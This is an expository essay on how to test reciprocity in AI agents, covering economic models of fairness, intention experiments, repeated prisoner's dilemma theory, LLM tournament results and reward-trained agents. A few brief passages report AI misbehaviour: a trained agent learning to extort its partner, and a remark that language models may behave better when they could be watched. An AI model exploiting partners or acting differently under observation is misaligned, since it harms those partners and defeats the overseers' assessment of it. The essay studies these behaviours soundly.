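Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher thought that people also care about unequal results as such. In *A theory of reciprocity* (2006), they used a questionnaire on how people judge kindness, then built a model that includes both the outcome and the intention behind it. The model multiplies the gap between the two players' payoffs by an intention factor. The factor is 1 when the partner deliberately chose an unequal split over a reasonable alternative. If the partner had no better alternative, the factor drops to a minimum between 0 and 1 that varies from person to person. For example,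 an offer of 2 out of 10 leaves the responder with a gap of −6. If the proposer could have split the money evenly, the responder rates the offer's kindness at −6. If the proposer had no choice, a responder whose minimum is 0.3 rates it at −1.8. The minimum sets how much an unavoidable gap counts, from not at all at 0 to fully at 1.

The alternative could also favour the responder, which makes the offer more understandable. If the proposer's only other option had been to keep 3 and give 7, that option would have left it 4 points behind the responder, so the factor would be 1 − 4 ÷ 6, or one third.

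The rival theory does without intentions. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A theory of fairness, competition and cooperation*, built a model on inequity aversion alone. For two players, the formula is:

U = own payoff − α × (amount by which the player is behind) − β × (amount by which it is ahead)

Only one of the two penalties applies at a time, and being behind usually hurts more than being ahead, so α is at least as large as β. A responder offered 2 out of 10 gets 2 − 6α from accepting and 0 from rejecting, so it rejects if α is above one third. Its choice doesn't depend on who made the offer or what other offers were possible.

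Inequity aversion also makes players sensitive to cost. A player who is behind will pay to reduce its partner's payoff as long as the partner is still ahead and the price is below α ÷ (1 + α), which is 0.5 when α is 1. A demand for punishment that falls as the price rises, like the one Anderson and Putterman measured, therefore doesn't help in choosing between the theories. Rabin's example of a forced cooperator does, because the theories predict different choices. An inequity-averse player gets 4X from cooperating and 6X − 6βX from defecting, so it cooperates at any stake if β is at least one third, while Rabin's player always defects.

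The two revised models may be wrong to assume that each person has a single weight for reciprocity, which implies that those who punish hardest also reward most. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* reports that people who tended to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game were no more likely to behave generously or cooperatively when they played the dictator, trust and prisoner's dilemma games. A test of AI agents should therefore estimate rewarding and punishing separately, as Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk did for people.

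### Experiments that separate intentions from outcomes

Sally Blount (1995) varied who chose the offer in an ultimatum game. In the ordinary version, the proposer chose it and kept whatever the responder didn't get. In the other two, a computer drew the offer at random or a third person with nothing to gain picked it, so a low offer was not a sign of the proposer's greed. Responders should have accepted any positive amount in those two versions if only intentions mattered, and demanded the same minimum in all three if only the split mattered.

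Responders accepted significantly lower offers when a random device chose the offer than when the proposer did, which inequity aversion can't explain. They didn't accept significantly lower offers when a disinterested person chose, even though rejecting would have punished a proposer who hadn't chosen the offer. A random draw is therefore a cleaner control than a disinterested person's choice.

Describing a random split to AI agents needs careful wording. A human subject who reads "a computer chose the split" understands that nobody is to blame, but an AI agent's usual partner is a computer program, so the agent could take the phrase to mean that its partner chose. The prompt should say that the split came from a random draw, give the odds, and state that the partner had no influence on it.

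In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) gave the proposer a choice between two offers and varied one of them. The fixed offer was 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. The alternative was 5/5, 2/8, 10/0, or another 8/2, which left no real choice. Responders rejected the 8/2 offer at systematically different rates depending on the alternative. In the working-paper version, Falk and colleagues concluded that their data ruled out both models based only on intentions and models based only on payoffs.

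A larger online experiment, with 427 student responders in Hamburg in 2013 and 2014, used the same method with a wider set of games. These are the rejection rates for 8/2 in five of them:

| What else the proposer could have offered | Responders who rejected 8/2 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 36% |
| Only something worse for the responder | 32% |
| An even split, 5/5 | 57% |
| A split that left the responder ahead (two games) | 48% and 49% |

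Every responder who rejected lost 2 points and took 8 from the proposer, so these amounts can't explain the differences in rejection rates. The rate was 21 percentage points higher when the proposer could have chosen an even split than when the proposer had no choice. But more than a third of responders still rejected when the proposer had no choice, and the obvious explanation is that they disliked the unequal split. Rejection rates might have been lower with more money at risk. Only one pair in ten was paid, for one game drawn at random, so a responder could expect to lose very little by rejecting.

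The Falk–Fischbacher model fits most of this pattern, but it predicts different rates for the two games in the last row, where the observed difference of one point was not significant. It also did badly when proposers had four options. In one game, adding options to the choice between 8/2 and 5/5 reduced rejections from 57 to 50 percent, even though the even split was still available and the model's intention factor stayed at 1. The Dufwenberg–Kirchsteiger model did worse. It implies that nobody should reject 8/2 when the only alternative was a lower offer, but 32 percent did. An experimenter can conclude that the partner's options matter without relying on any of these formulas to predict exactly how much.

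David Levine (1998) offered another explanation for such results. A proposer who picks 8/2 over 5/5 reveals that it is spiteful, and responders may be reacting to its character instead of to the act. If so, a responder who already knew the proposer's character would respond the same way whatever the proposer did. Experimenters can test this with AI agents by describing the partner's fixed rule in full beforehand, then checking whether the agent still responds to individual moves.

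Tests of rewards need a different control, since people may also return money in a trust game because they dislike having more than the other player. James Cox (2004) compared the trust game with two dictator games.

In the trust game, both players start with 10 points. Suppose the first player sends 5, which the experimenter triples, so the first now has 5 and the second has 25. The second player then returns 7. In one control, the experimenter gives the first player 5 points and the second 25 at the start, and the second can give some away. If the second player gives 4 in the control, then only 3 of the 7 points returned in the trust game were a reward for the first player's decision to send. The other 4 came from generosity or a dislike of inequality.

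In the other control, the first player can send money but the second can't send any back. If the first player sends 2 in this game and 5 in the trust game, it sends the extra 3 because it hopes to get something back. To the second player, money sent in the hope of a profit is a weaker sign of kindness than a gift.

The same method works for punishment. EconPort's *Mini-Ultimatum Game Experiment*, a teaching guide, adds two dictator controls to a small ultimatum game. One comparison separates the responder's negative reciprocity from inequality aversion, and the other separates the proposer's altruism from fear of rejection.

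### What the models require of an AI agent

To respond as these models describe, an agent has to know what its partner could have done and form a view of what the partner expected it to do. The prompt can list the partner's options, but expectations are harder to supply because they involve the agent's beliefs about its partner's beliefs. The models generally assume that these beliefs are correct, which is a strong assumption even for people.

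*Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games* (Dhaene and Bouckaert, 2007) measured these beliefs directly by asking subjects what they expected the other player to do and what they thought the other player expected of them. The subjects played a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a small ultimatum game. About 80 percent of first movers made a choice that was best for their earnings, best according to the Dufwenberg–Kirchsteiger model, or both. This standard is lenient because purely selfish choices meet it. Nearly all the other first movers were kinder than the theory allows. Second movers behaved in line with the theory. On average, the reported beliefs were accurate in the prisoner's dilemma but biased in the ultimatum game, so an experimenter who assumes correct beliefs may misjudge how kind a move seemed to the player who received it.

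The experimenter can tell an LLM agent in the prompt what its partner expected it to do: "Before moving, the other agent predicted that you would defect." A scripted partner makes no predictions, so this statement would be false. To make it true, the experimenter can use a second LLM agent as the partner, ask it for a prediction before it moves, and report its answer to the first agent.

Alternatively, the experimenter can ask the agent to estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely its partner thought the agent was to cooperate. The answer then becomes part of the record the agent reads when it chooses, and may influence the choice. With LLM agents, unlike human subjects, the experimenter can avoid this by copying the conversation just before the decision, asking one copy for its belief and the other for its move, and repeating this many times.

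An agent's stated belief may not be the one that drives its choice. The agent states its belief and its move in separate pieces of text. A model that has learned from many explanations of cooperation can state a sensible belief while its move depends on something else, such as the word "defect" in the rules. The reasons an agent gives afterwards may also differ from what drove its choice. Leng and Yuan examined GPT-4's explanations of its decisions, and such explanations are useful for finding hypotheses. To test whether a belief matters, the experimenter has to change the belief and see whether the choice changes.

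The prompt's wording could still cause a change in the agent's choice. Leng and Yuan cite George Gui and Olivier Toubia's warning that altering a prompt may change more than the experimenter intended. An agent told that its partner expected it to defect might take this as a hint about how to play.

Forcing the partner's move in half the trials helps to separate the two. Suppose the second player in the earlier example has a Y of 0.25 and its partner has just cooperated. If the partner was free to choose, the player should cooperate when told that the partner expected defection, and defect when told that the partner expected cooperation. If the rules forced the partner to cooperate, the move shows no kindness whatever the partner expected, so the player should defect either way. An agent that merely follows the hint would react to the stated expectation as strongly when the partner's move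 was forced as when it was free. An agent that is only averse to inequality would make the same choice in all four cases.

Experimenters have fewer ways to test this view in reward-trained agents. Most of these agents cannot report a belief or be told one in words, so the experimenter can vary only the options that the partner visibly has. This works only if the agent can observe those options and met partners with different options during training. Otherwise it has had no opportunity to learn that an option the partner turned down could matter.

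## The view that reciprocity is a strategy for repeated play

Two agents that trade every week have a reason to treat each other well that strangers don't, because each can stop cooperating the next week. On this view, a test should check whether each agent responds to the other's behaviour in a way that keeps both cooperating. It doesn't matter whether an agent returns a favour because it values reciprocity or because it wants another favour, since the company using the agent receives the same goods at the same price.

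The classic evidence comes from Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma against each other many times. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's previous move. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) lists the four features that Axelrod thought explained its success: it starts by cooperating, is easy for a partner to understand, retaliates, and forgives. Tit-for-tat needs no beliefs about its partner's intentions and no standard of fairness.

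### When retaliation pays

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose that after each round there is another with probability δ, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger.

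A player that defects first gains 2 immediately (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). The expected number of later rounds is δ ÷ (1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good as defecting if:

2 × δ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ ½

When δ is ½, the players expect one more round on average, and the loss from defecting cancels the gain. When δ is 0.8, they expect four more, so a player who defects gains 2 and then loses 8.

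When retaliation is milder, future rounds must count for more to sustain cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect, cooperate in the next round to make peace, and then defect again, earning 5 and 0 in alternate rounds. Steady cooperation earns more only if δ is above ⅔.

The threat of permanent retaliation is credible because a player that expects its partner to defect earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the result in *CoopEval*. In repeated play, self-interested players can sustain any outcome that is better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium, as long as the chance of another round is high enough. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies that no player can gain by abandoning alone. Constant defection also remains stable, so the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible.

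A known last round undermines this logic. If both players know that round ten is the last, nobody can punish a defection in it, so both should defect. Cooperating in round nine then can't secure cooperation in round ten, so both should defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People don't play this way, and David Kreps and colleagues offered one explanation in 1982. Even a selfish player may do well to cooperate until near the end if its partner might be someone who returns cooperation.

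An experimenter can test whether an agent responds to the prospect of future rounds by changing how likely another round is. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes a tournament with two versions of the game, one lasting exactly 50 rounds and one with a 5 percent chance of ending after each round. The second version lasts 20 rounds on average, so the versions differ in length as well as in whether players can know which round is the last. Setting the fixed game to 20 rounds would remove most of the difference in length.

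In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues tried continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the models' cooperation hardly changed. They note that Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) also found little effect in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. The *CoopEval* result does not show that the models ignore the future, because with that game's payoffs grim trigger again supports cooperation from ½ upwards, so a perfectly strategic player could behave identically at all three values. Comparing 0.2 with 0.8 would be more informative, since they lie on either side of that threshold.

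### The reciprocity index

A simple measure of conditional behaviour compares how often an agent cooperates after each of its partner's moves. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, calls the difference the reciprocity index:

reciprocity index = rate of cooperation after the partner cooperated − rate of cooperation after the partner defected

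An agent that cooperates 90 percent of the time after cooperation and 5 percent after defection scores 85. Agents that always cooperate or always defect score 0.

A high score doesn't show that the agent gave anything up. The agent loses no points through this kind of "punishment". Returning cooperation earns it 3 points instead of 5, but before the last round it may recover those 2 points through its partner's later cooperation. The loss is certain only in the last round, so a purely selfish agent could score close to 100 over the first nine rounds.

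The index is also a poor measure of forgiveness. Suppose a partner defects in round three and cooperates in every other round. Tit-for-tat retaliates in round four and cooperates again from round five, while grim trigger never cooperates again. Neither cooperates immediately after a defection, so the half of the index that measures this is 0 for both. To measure forgiveness, the experimenter has to look at what the agent does after the partner resumes cooperating.

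### Twenty-five models in repeated games

Affonso tested 25 language models from seven developers on 38 games, which ranged from auctions to bargaining. Ten were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Each prompt gave the rules, the total number of rounds (usually ten) and the full history. The options had neutral labels such as J and F, so a model couldn't react to the word "defect".

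The models played the competitive and coordination games similarly but differed greatly in how often they cooperated, from 1.5 percent of the time for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso cites an average of about 37 percent for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

Affonso sorted the models by how often they cooperated after their partner cooperated and after it defected. Ten were "strict reciprocators", which cooperated more than 60 percent of the time after cooperation and less than 10 percent after defection. Three Gemini models were "grudge-holders", which cooperated less than 3 percent of the time after defection. Eight more showed moderate or weak reciprocity, and three defected almost regardless of what their partner did. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defection (22 percent) than after cooperation (14 percent).

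These results are for five of the models, in percent:

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Index | Cooperation in round 9 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 88.3 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 79.9 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 74.7 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 70.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
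| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The first four models have fairly similar scores on the index, but they behave differently in the last round. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in more than half of their last rounds, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. An experimenter who reported only the index would miss this difference.

The label "grudge-holder" is stronger than the data support, since tit-for-tat would also meet the stated definition. GPT-4.1 meets it too, although Affonso lists that model as a strict reciprocator.

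Comparisons between the models need care because they didn't all play the same partners. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, copies of themselves and scripted partners, five times per combination. The nine frontier models, including the four larger Claude models, played only scripted partners, once per combination. One game against tit-for-tat isn't enough to tell how a model would usually play against it, especially since Affonso set the temperature to 1, which makes choices vary. Averages over many games are more reliable, but the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's overall cooperation rate still runs from 64 to 79 percent.

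The partners also affect the totals. In the rounds used for the index, partners had just cooperated 72 percent of the time with Opus 4.6 but only 50 percent of the time with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.6's two conditional rates imply that it cooperated in about 68 percent of those rounds, but they would imply only 49 percent if its partners had cooperated as rarely as Haiku's. The models' own moves partly caused the difference between partners, since a tit-for-tat partner copies the model's last move. Even so, that difference probably explains part of the 30-point gap that Affonso reports between the cheaper and the frontier Claude models.

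Cooperation also changed between model generations. Among OpenAI's "mini" models, it fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's "Flash" models, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 percent for 2.5 and 56.8 percent for 3. Not every later model followed its developer's trend. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7 percent of the time, down from 56.2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

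Older models behaved differently. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were more inclined to cooperate than people. Llama 2 switched abruptly from something like grim trigger to constant cooperation once its partner's chance of defecting fell below 30 percent. A company that replaces one model with its successor therefore can't assume the new one will treat partners the same way. Both developers have released newer models since Affonso's tests.

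### Removing the reason to be strategic

Language models often give strategic reasons for cooperating. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasoning of a consistently cooperative model. When it could see only the last two rounds, it weighed the temptation to undercut its partner against the risk of punishment in the next round. When it could see 80 rounds, it described a long pattern of cooperation and referred to tit-for-tat. Both reasons are instrumental, but stated reasons can mislead, so a better test is to remove any possible later gain and check whether the agent still reciprocates.

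One way to test whether an agent reciprocates only as a strategy for repeated play is to look at a round that it knows is the last. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell from 54 percent to zero in the last round, which suggests that its earlier cooperation was strategic. Opus 4.6 cooperated as often in round ten, the last, as in round nine, while people typically cooperate in 10 to 20 percent of last rounds. Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 and similar models value cooperation in itself, and notes that their reasoning still mentions fairness at the end. He concedes that they may not have worked out what the last round means for them.

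An experimenter can test whether an agent cooperates in round ten out of ignorance by copying the conversation just before that round and asking the agent in the copy whether another round will follow and which option earns more. If the agent answers correctly there and still cooperates in the original conversation, ignorance is a poor explanation.

Even then, the 57 percent doesn't measure positive reciprocity, because it pools all the cooperation games and all the partners, including partners that had just defected. The amount a player gives up by cooperating also varies between the games. In the standard prisoner's dilemma it is 2 points against a cooperator, but in one of the public goods games each token contributed returns 0.8 to the contributor, who therefore loses only 0.2. A clean measure would compare cooperation in the last round of one game after the partner had cooperated and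 after it had defected.

Another way is to play only once. Tewolde and colleagues gave six models four one-shot games: a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which a player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. Five models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game. But the researchers told every model to maximise its own points, whereas the sample prompt in Affonso's paper sets no goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in both studies and cooperated more in Affonso's last rounds, but it's unclear whether this was because of the missing instruction or the nine rounds before them.

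A one-shot game with simultaneous moves also gives the agent nothing to reciprocate. If the agent cooperates, it may be generous, or it may expect a similar agent to make the same choice. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) studied seven frontier models and found that their apparent preference for copies of themselves depended on this expectation. The models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices they took to be correlated with their own. Letting a scripted partner move first solves both problems, because the agent has a move to respond to and its own choice is no longer evidence about what the partner will do.

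A one-off sacrifice can also benefit an agent by improving its reputation, so an experimenter should check whether the agent still makes it when nobody else will learn of it. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, tested this with agents built on GPT-4o. The agent watched a player keep all of its $10 instead of sharing, and could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. The agent then played a trust game with a newcomer. The newcomer knew whether the agent had punished the player in the public condition but not in the private condition, where the agent knew that the newcomer lacked this information.

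The agents punished 64.8 percent of the time in public and 48.9 percent in private. Cross and colleagues attribute the 16-point difference to reputation and the rest to intrinsic motives. The first claim is reasonable, since newcomers trusted punishers more, sending them 50 percent of their money compared with 41 percent for agents that hadn't punished. If newcomers also started with $10, the extra money came to $2.70 after the experimenter tripled it. That is slightly more than the $2 fee, so a punisher would profit only if it kept most of the extra money.

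The second claim is weaker. Without personas (short descriptions of a character for the model to play), every agent punished. The researchers added personas to get the variation seen in people, and each agent first had to describe its approach to fairness versus maximising its own payoff. The private rate of 48.9 percent may depend heavily on which characters the researchers wrote. Because the agent was a bystander, its punishment also enforced a norm instead of repaying unkindness towards itself.

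Defenders of the strategic view can reply that none of this matters while two agents keep trading. But commercial relationships end, and a supplier's agent that cooperated on every earlier delivery could cheat on the last. To predict when an agent will stop cooperating, a company needs to know whether its cooperation depends on expecting future trade.

### Reciprocity learned from reward

Researchers faced the same problem earlier with reward-trained agents. If each agent learns to raise its own reward and treats its partner's behaviour as fixed, both tend to learn to defect. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, which changes what each agent tries to improve:

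- An ordinary learner raises its reward against its partner's current behaviour.
- An opponent-aware learner predicts how its partner's behaviour will change in the next step of learning, and raises its reward against that changed partner.

The predicted change depends on what the agent does. If the agent cooperates only with cooperators, its partner will earn more by cooperating and will learn to do so. The agent therefore benefits from reciprocating. Two such learners arrived at something like tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their reciprocity was instrumental by design, since its purpose was to influence what the partner learned.

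The method needed a model of how the partner learns. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Chris Lu and colleagues removed this requirement by having an agent play repeatedly against learning partners and learn by trial and error how to influence them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, their agent learned extortion, a conditional strategy under which the partner does best by cooperating but the extortioner takes most of the gain. This complicates the strategic view, because behaviour that keeps a partner cooperating can still exploit it. Dereck Piche and colleagues have since applied opponent-aware training to language models.

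Eccles and colleagues took a different approach and rewarded reciprocity directly. They trained two kinds of agent together. "Innovators" cared only about the game's own reward. "Imitators" got that reward too, but lost some of it whenever their behaviour was nicer or nastier than the innovator's:

added reward = −(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)²

In one version, the researchers defined niceness by hand. In the other, a neural network learned to measure it by estimating how much each of the innovator's actions raised or lowered the imitator's expected reward. Older actions counted for less, so imitators eventually forgave.

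The simplest test was a game called Coins, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Under the hand-made definition, a player's niceness falls by 1 each time it steals a coin in this way. If the innovator has just stolen a coin and the imitator has stolen none, their niceness differs by 1, and the imitator can close the gap by stealing one back. Retaliating also earns the imitator a point, so it is not a sacrifice, but the imitator does give up points when it leaves a cooperative innovator's coins alone.

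Pairs with an imitator earned more in total than pairs of selfish agents, but didn't reach the near-perfect cooperation of an earlier method that trained separate cooperating and defecting behaviours in advance. Imitators also improved results for groups of five in two more complex games, about harvesting a shared resource and cleaning a river. When training continued without the imitators to retaliate, the innovators went back to free-riding, which revealed that their cooperation had been instrumental. The imitators, in contrast, reciprocated because the designers rewarded them for it. Watching the two kinds play together wouldn't have been enough to tell these motives apart.

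### Reputation, mediators and contracts

If the aim is simply to get agents to cooperate, reciprocity has competitors. Tewolde and colleagues compared several mechanisms in the same four games, with the same six models playing each other in every combination:

- **Repetition.** The same players met again with probability 0.8 and saw the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Partners changed every round, but each player saw its new partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners.
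- **Mediation.** Players could hand their decision to a mediator, whose published plan depended on who else had done so.
- **Contracts.** Players could agree on payments between themselves that depended on what each of them did.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. A contract can make cooperation the better choice even in a single round. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. If both players sign a contract that makes any defector give the other player 2 points, a lone defector ends with 1 and its partner with 2. Two defectors give each other 2 points, so they still end with 1 each. Under the contract, a player therefore gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does.

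The researchers put the payoffs from all four games on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | Average payoff | After the better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not calculated |
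| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever model earns most. Repetition did almost as well as contracts there, and it needed no one to enforce an agreement. It did considerably worse in the original mix of models, partly because some models defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Each combination was run only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any one pairing.

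Reputation was the least effective mechanism, although in theory the fuller version can sustain cooperation as well as any other. The models punished partners with a bad reputation but did not reward those with a good one. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, and they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Giving the models more information about a partner's past reduced cooperation, even though it could help them tell an unprovoked defection from a justified one.

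## The view that the tests lose their meaning without human motives

The views so far all assume that losing points in a game leaves an agent worse off, but a sceptic denies this. A student who pays $2 to punish a stranger goes home with $2 less, whereas when a language model gives up 2 points, a program subtracts 2 from a number and puts the result in the next prompt. The model can't spend the points it keeps, and once the conversation ends, no one is worse off for the points it gave up.

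The sceptic also argues that a model that rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game may only be completing a familiar story, since it has probably been trained on many accounts of how people play the game. A novelist can write a character who buys less bread when the price rises, but the novel would not be a way to measure demand for bread.

### Smith's conditions for a real payoff

Economists had to solve a version of this problem for people, since a laboratory token is worthless in itself. Vernon Smith gave the standard solution in *Experimental economics* (1976) and extended it in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982). The experimenter promises to exchange tokens for cash at a known rate. People want more cash, so they want more tokens, and the experimenter controls what each token is worth to them. In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation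 Theory* (1980), Smith compared holding tokens to owning shares, which have value only because they give their holder a claim on a company's earnings. Sceptics object that the points given to a model carry no claim on anything.

Healy (2026) lists Smith's conditions in the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*. Four of them concern the payoffs:

- **Nonsatiation.** The subject always wants more of the reward.
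- **Saliency.** The reward depends on what the subject does, and the subject knows how. A flat fee for turning up doesn't count.
- **Dominance.** The reward outweighs the subject's other costs and motives, such as the effort of thinking.
- **Privacy.** Each subject knows only its own payoff.

| Condition | Person paid in cash | LLM agent | Reward-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsatiation | Holds for ordinary sums | Holds only if the prompt or earlier training makes the agent act as if more is better | Holds in training, which strengthens whatever earns more reward |
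| Saliency | Holds | A number in the prompt depends on the choice, but usually nothing else does | Holds in training; afterwards the choice no longer changes the agent |
| Dominance | Holds if the sums are large enough | Larger numbers may not outweigh trained habits such as helpfulness | Holds if the game's payoff is the only reward |
| Privacy | The experimenter can hide the others' payoffs | The prompt can leave them out | The agent's inputs can leave them out |

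No test of reciprocity can fully meet the last two conditions, dominance and privacy, even with people. Under privacy, a player can't see what its partner received, so it can't tell whether the partner was kind. Under dominance, money outweighs everything else, so a player will never pay to punish a stranger. Healy notes that Smith was mainly interested in markets, where concern for other people's earnings gets in the way. Experiments on reciprocity set out to measure that concern, so they relax both conditions on purpose. The sceptic's case against testing AI agents therefore has to rest on nonsatiation and saliency.

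An LLM agent can still satisfy nonsatiation in a limited sense. Smith accepted in 1980 that a make-believe profit may have "game value" to a player, and that this is not a problem as long as the player values a larger profit more. But he warned that when subjects only act as if profits were real, the results are more likely to vary with the experimenter, the subjects and the complexity of the task.

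An experimenter can check whether an agent values points by asking it to choose between 5 points and 8 points when nobody else is affected. As Smith wrote in *Method in Experiment* (2002), every experiment also tests side assumptions, such as that the payoffs were adequate. If an agent punishes as readily at a fee of 5 as at a fee of 2, it may be indifferent to cost, or it may never have valued the points. If it doesn't reliably take the 8 points, its choices about punishment can't show whether it is sensitive to cost.

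### What promised money does

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, agree that nobody can pay a language model. The nearest substitute is to describe a payment and ask the model to maximise it. Of 12 published experiments they reviewed, four described a hypothetical payment, two did so only for some tasks, and six did not. In their own tests of four models, leaving out the payment did not substantially change how consistent the models' choices were. Some older models rejected the premise, and one replied that it could not "accept tokens as payment".

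In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) promised 23 models $0.50 for each correct answer in tasks such as adding numbers and solving sudoku puzzles. Average accuracy was 68.6 percent with the promise and 68.1 percent when the prompt said there would be no payment. The researchers conclude that a model has no effort to adjust, because each question sets off a fixed computation. That conclusion is too strong for models that reason before they answer, since they can vary how much reasoning they write. But the result shows that a promise of money isn't a motive in itself.

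This evidence gives the sceptic little further support. The promised money was a bonus for working harder, whereas the fee in a punishment game is part of the choice itself. An agent could ignore a bonus for correct sums and still turn down a bad trade.

### What has no counterpart

A person who pays to punish someone has less money to spend after the experiment. An LLM agent's loss changes only the text it reads next. A reward-trained agent falls between the two, because losing reward during training has a lasting effect on it even if it feels nothing.

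People may also punish because they are angry or because getting even is satisfying. That satisfaction can partly make up for the fee, which helps explain why people pay to punish strangers. A model can write that it is furious, and researchers can test whether models punish more when they write such things, but the statement isn't evidence that the model feels anger that punishing would relieve.

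An LLM agent also has no lasting self that enjoys what it saves. Suppose a company replaces the model behind its purchasing agent after the fifth round of a ten-round game and gives the new model the full record. Whatever the old model saved by holding back in round five stays in an account that a different model now manages. This rules out any explanation that depends on the agent looking forward to its own gain, but not the strategic view, because rewarding and punishing can raise the account's later balance whichever model manages it.

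The next difficulty is statistical, because testing 100 people shows how people differ, whereas 100 answers from one model all come from one set of learned parameters. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o gave away $50 of its $100 in all 100 dictator games and was willing to accept as little as $1 in all 100 ultimatum games. The spread of answers, measured as a share of the possible range and averaged over five decisions, was 0.231 for people, 0.218 for a small Llama model, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3. The literature review in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) likewise concludes that more capable models are more deterministic.

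Some researchers treat each answer as a draw from the whole human population, but 100 identical answers are hard to reconcile with that. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated a model's average gift without repeated draws, using the probabilities it assigned to its most likely next words. The sceptic is right that running one model many times doesn't show how AI agents behave in general. It can still describe that model precisely, which is all that a company choosing a model needs, provided the analysis doesn't count each run as a new subject.

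Anonymity is the last item on the list. Some experimenters take elaborate steps to convince people that nobody is watching. *Additional Instructions*, a sheet for human subjects, describes a procedure in which each person collects a sealed payment from a coded mailbox with a key that only they hold, so that even the experimenters never learn who chose what. An experimenter can promise an LLM agent secrecy in the prompt but can't demonstrate it, because somebody's program has to read the agent's choice and the agent can't inspect the mailbox. Chen and colleagues describe how developers train models towards answers that human evaluators prefer, so a model may have learned to look good to a reader whether or not the prompt mentions one. This objection holds for LLM agents but matters less for a reward-trained agent, which has no reason to behave better under observation unless observation affected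 its reward.

### Has the model read the answer?

If models imitate what they have read, they should make choices much like people's, and to some extent they do. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes ultimatum game data in which both models and people nearly always accepted offers of half or more and almost never accepted offers below 10 percent. It also reports a finding by Mei and colleagues that a random model's answer was, on average, more common among people than a random person's answer.

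The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can score as more human than a randomly chosen person just by giving the most common answer every time. Suppose half of all people give away 50 points out of 100 and the rest are spread evenly over ten other amounts. A model that always gives 50 matches 50 percent of people, while a randomly chosen person's answer matches, on average, only 27.5 percent.

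*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that models divide money more fairly than people do and cooperate more often in versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Simply copying human behaviour wouldn't produce these differences. But the 2025 review suggests that the extra generosity comes from later training in honesty and helpfulness. A sceptic can accept this and still see the behaviour as imitation, modified by that training.

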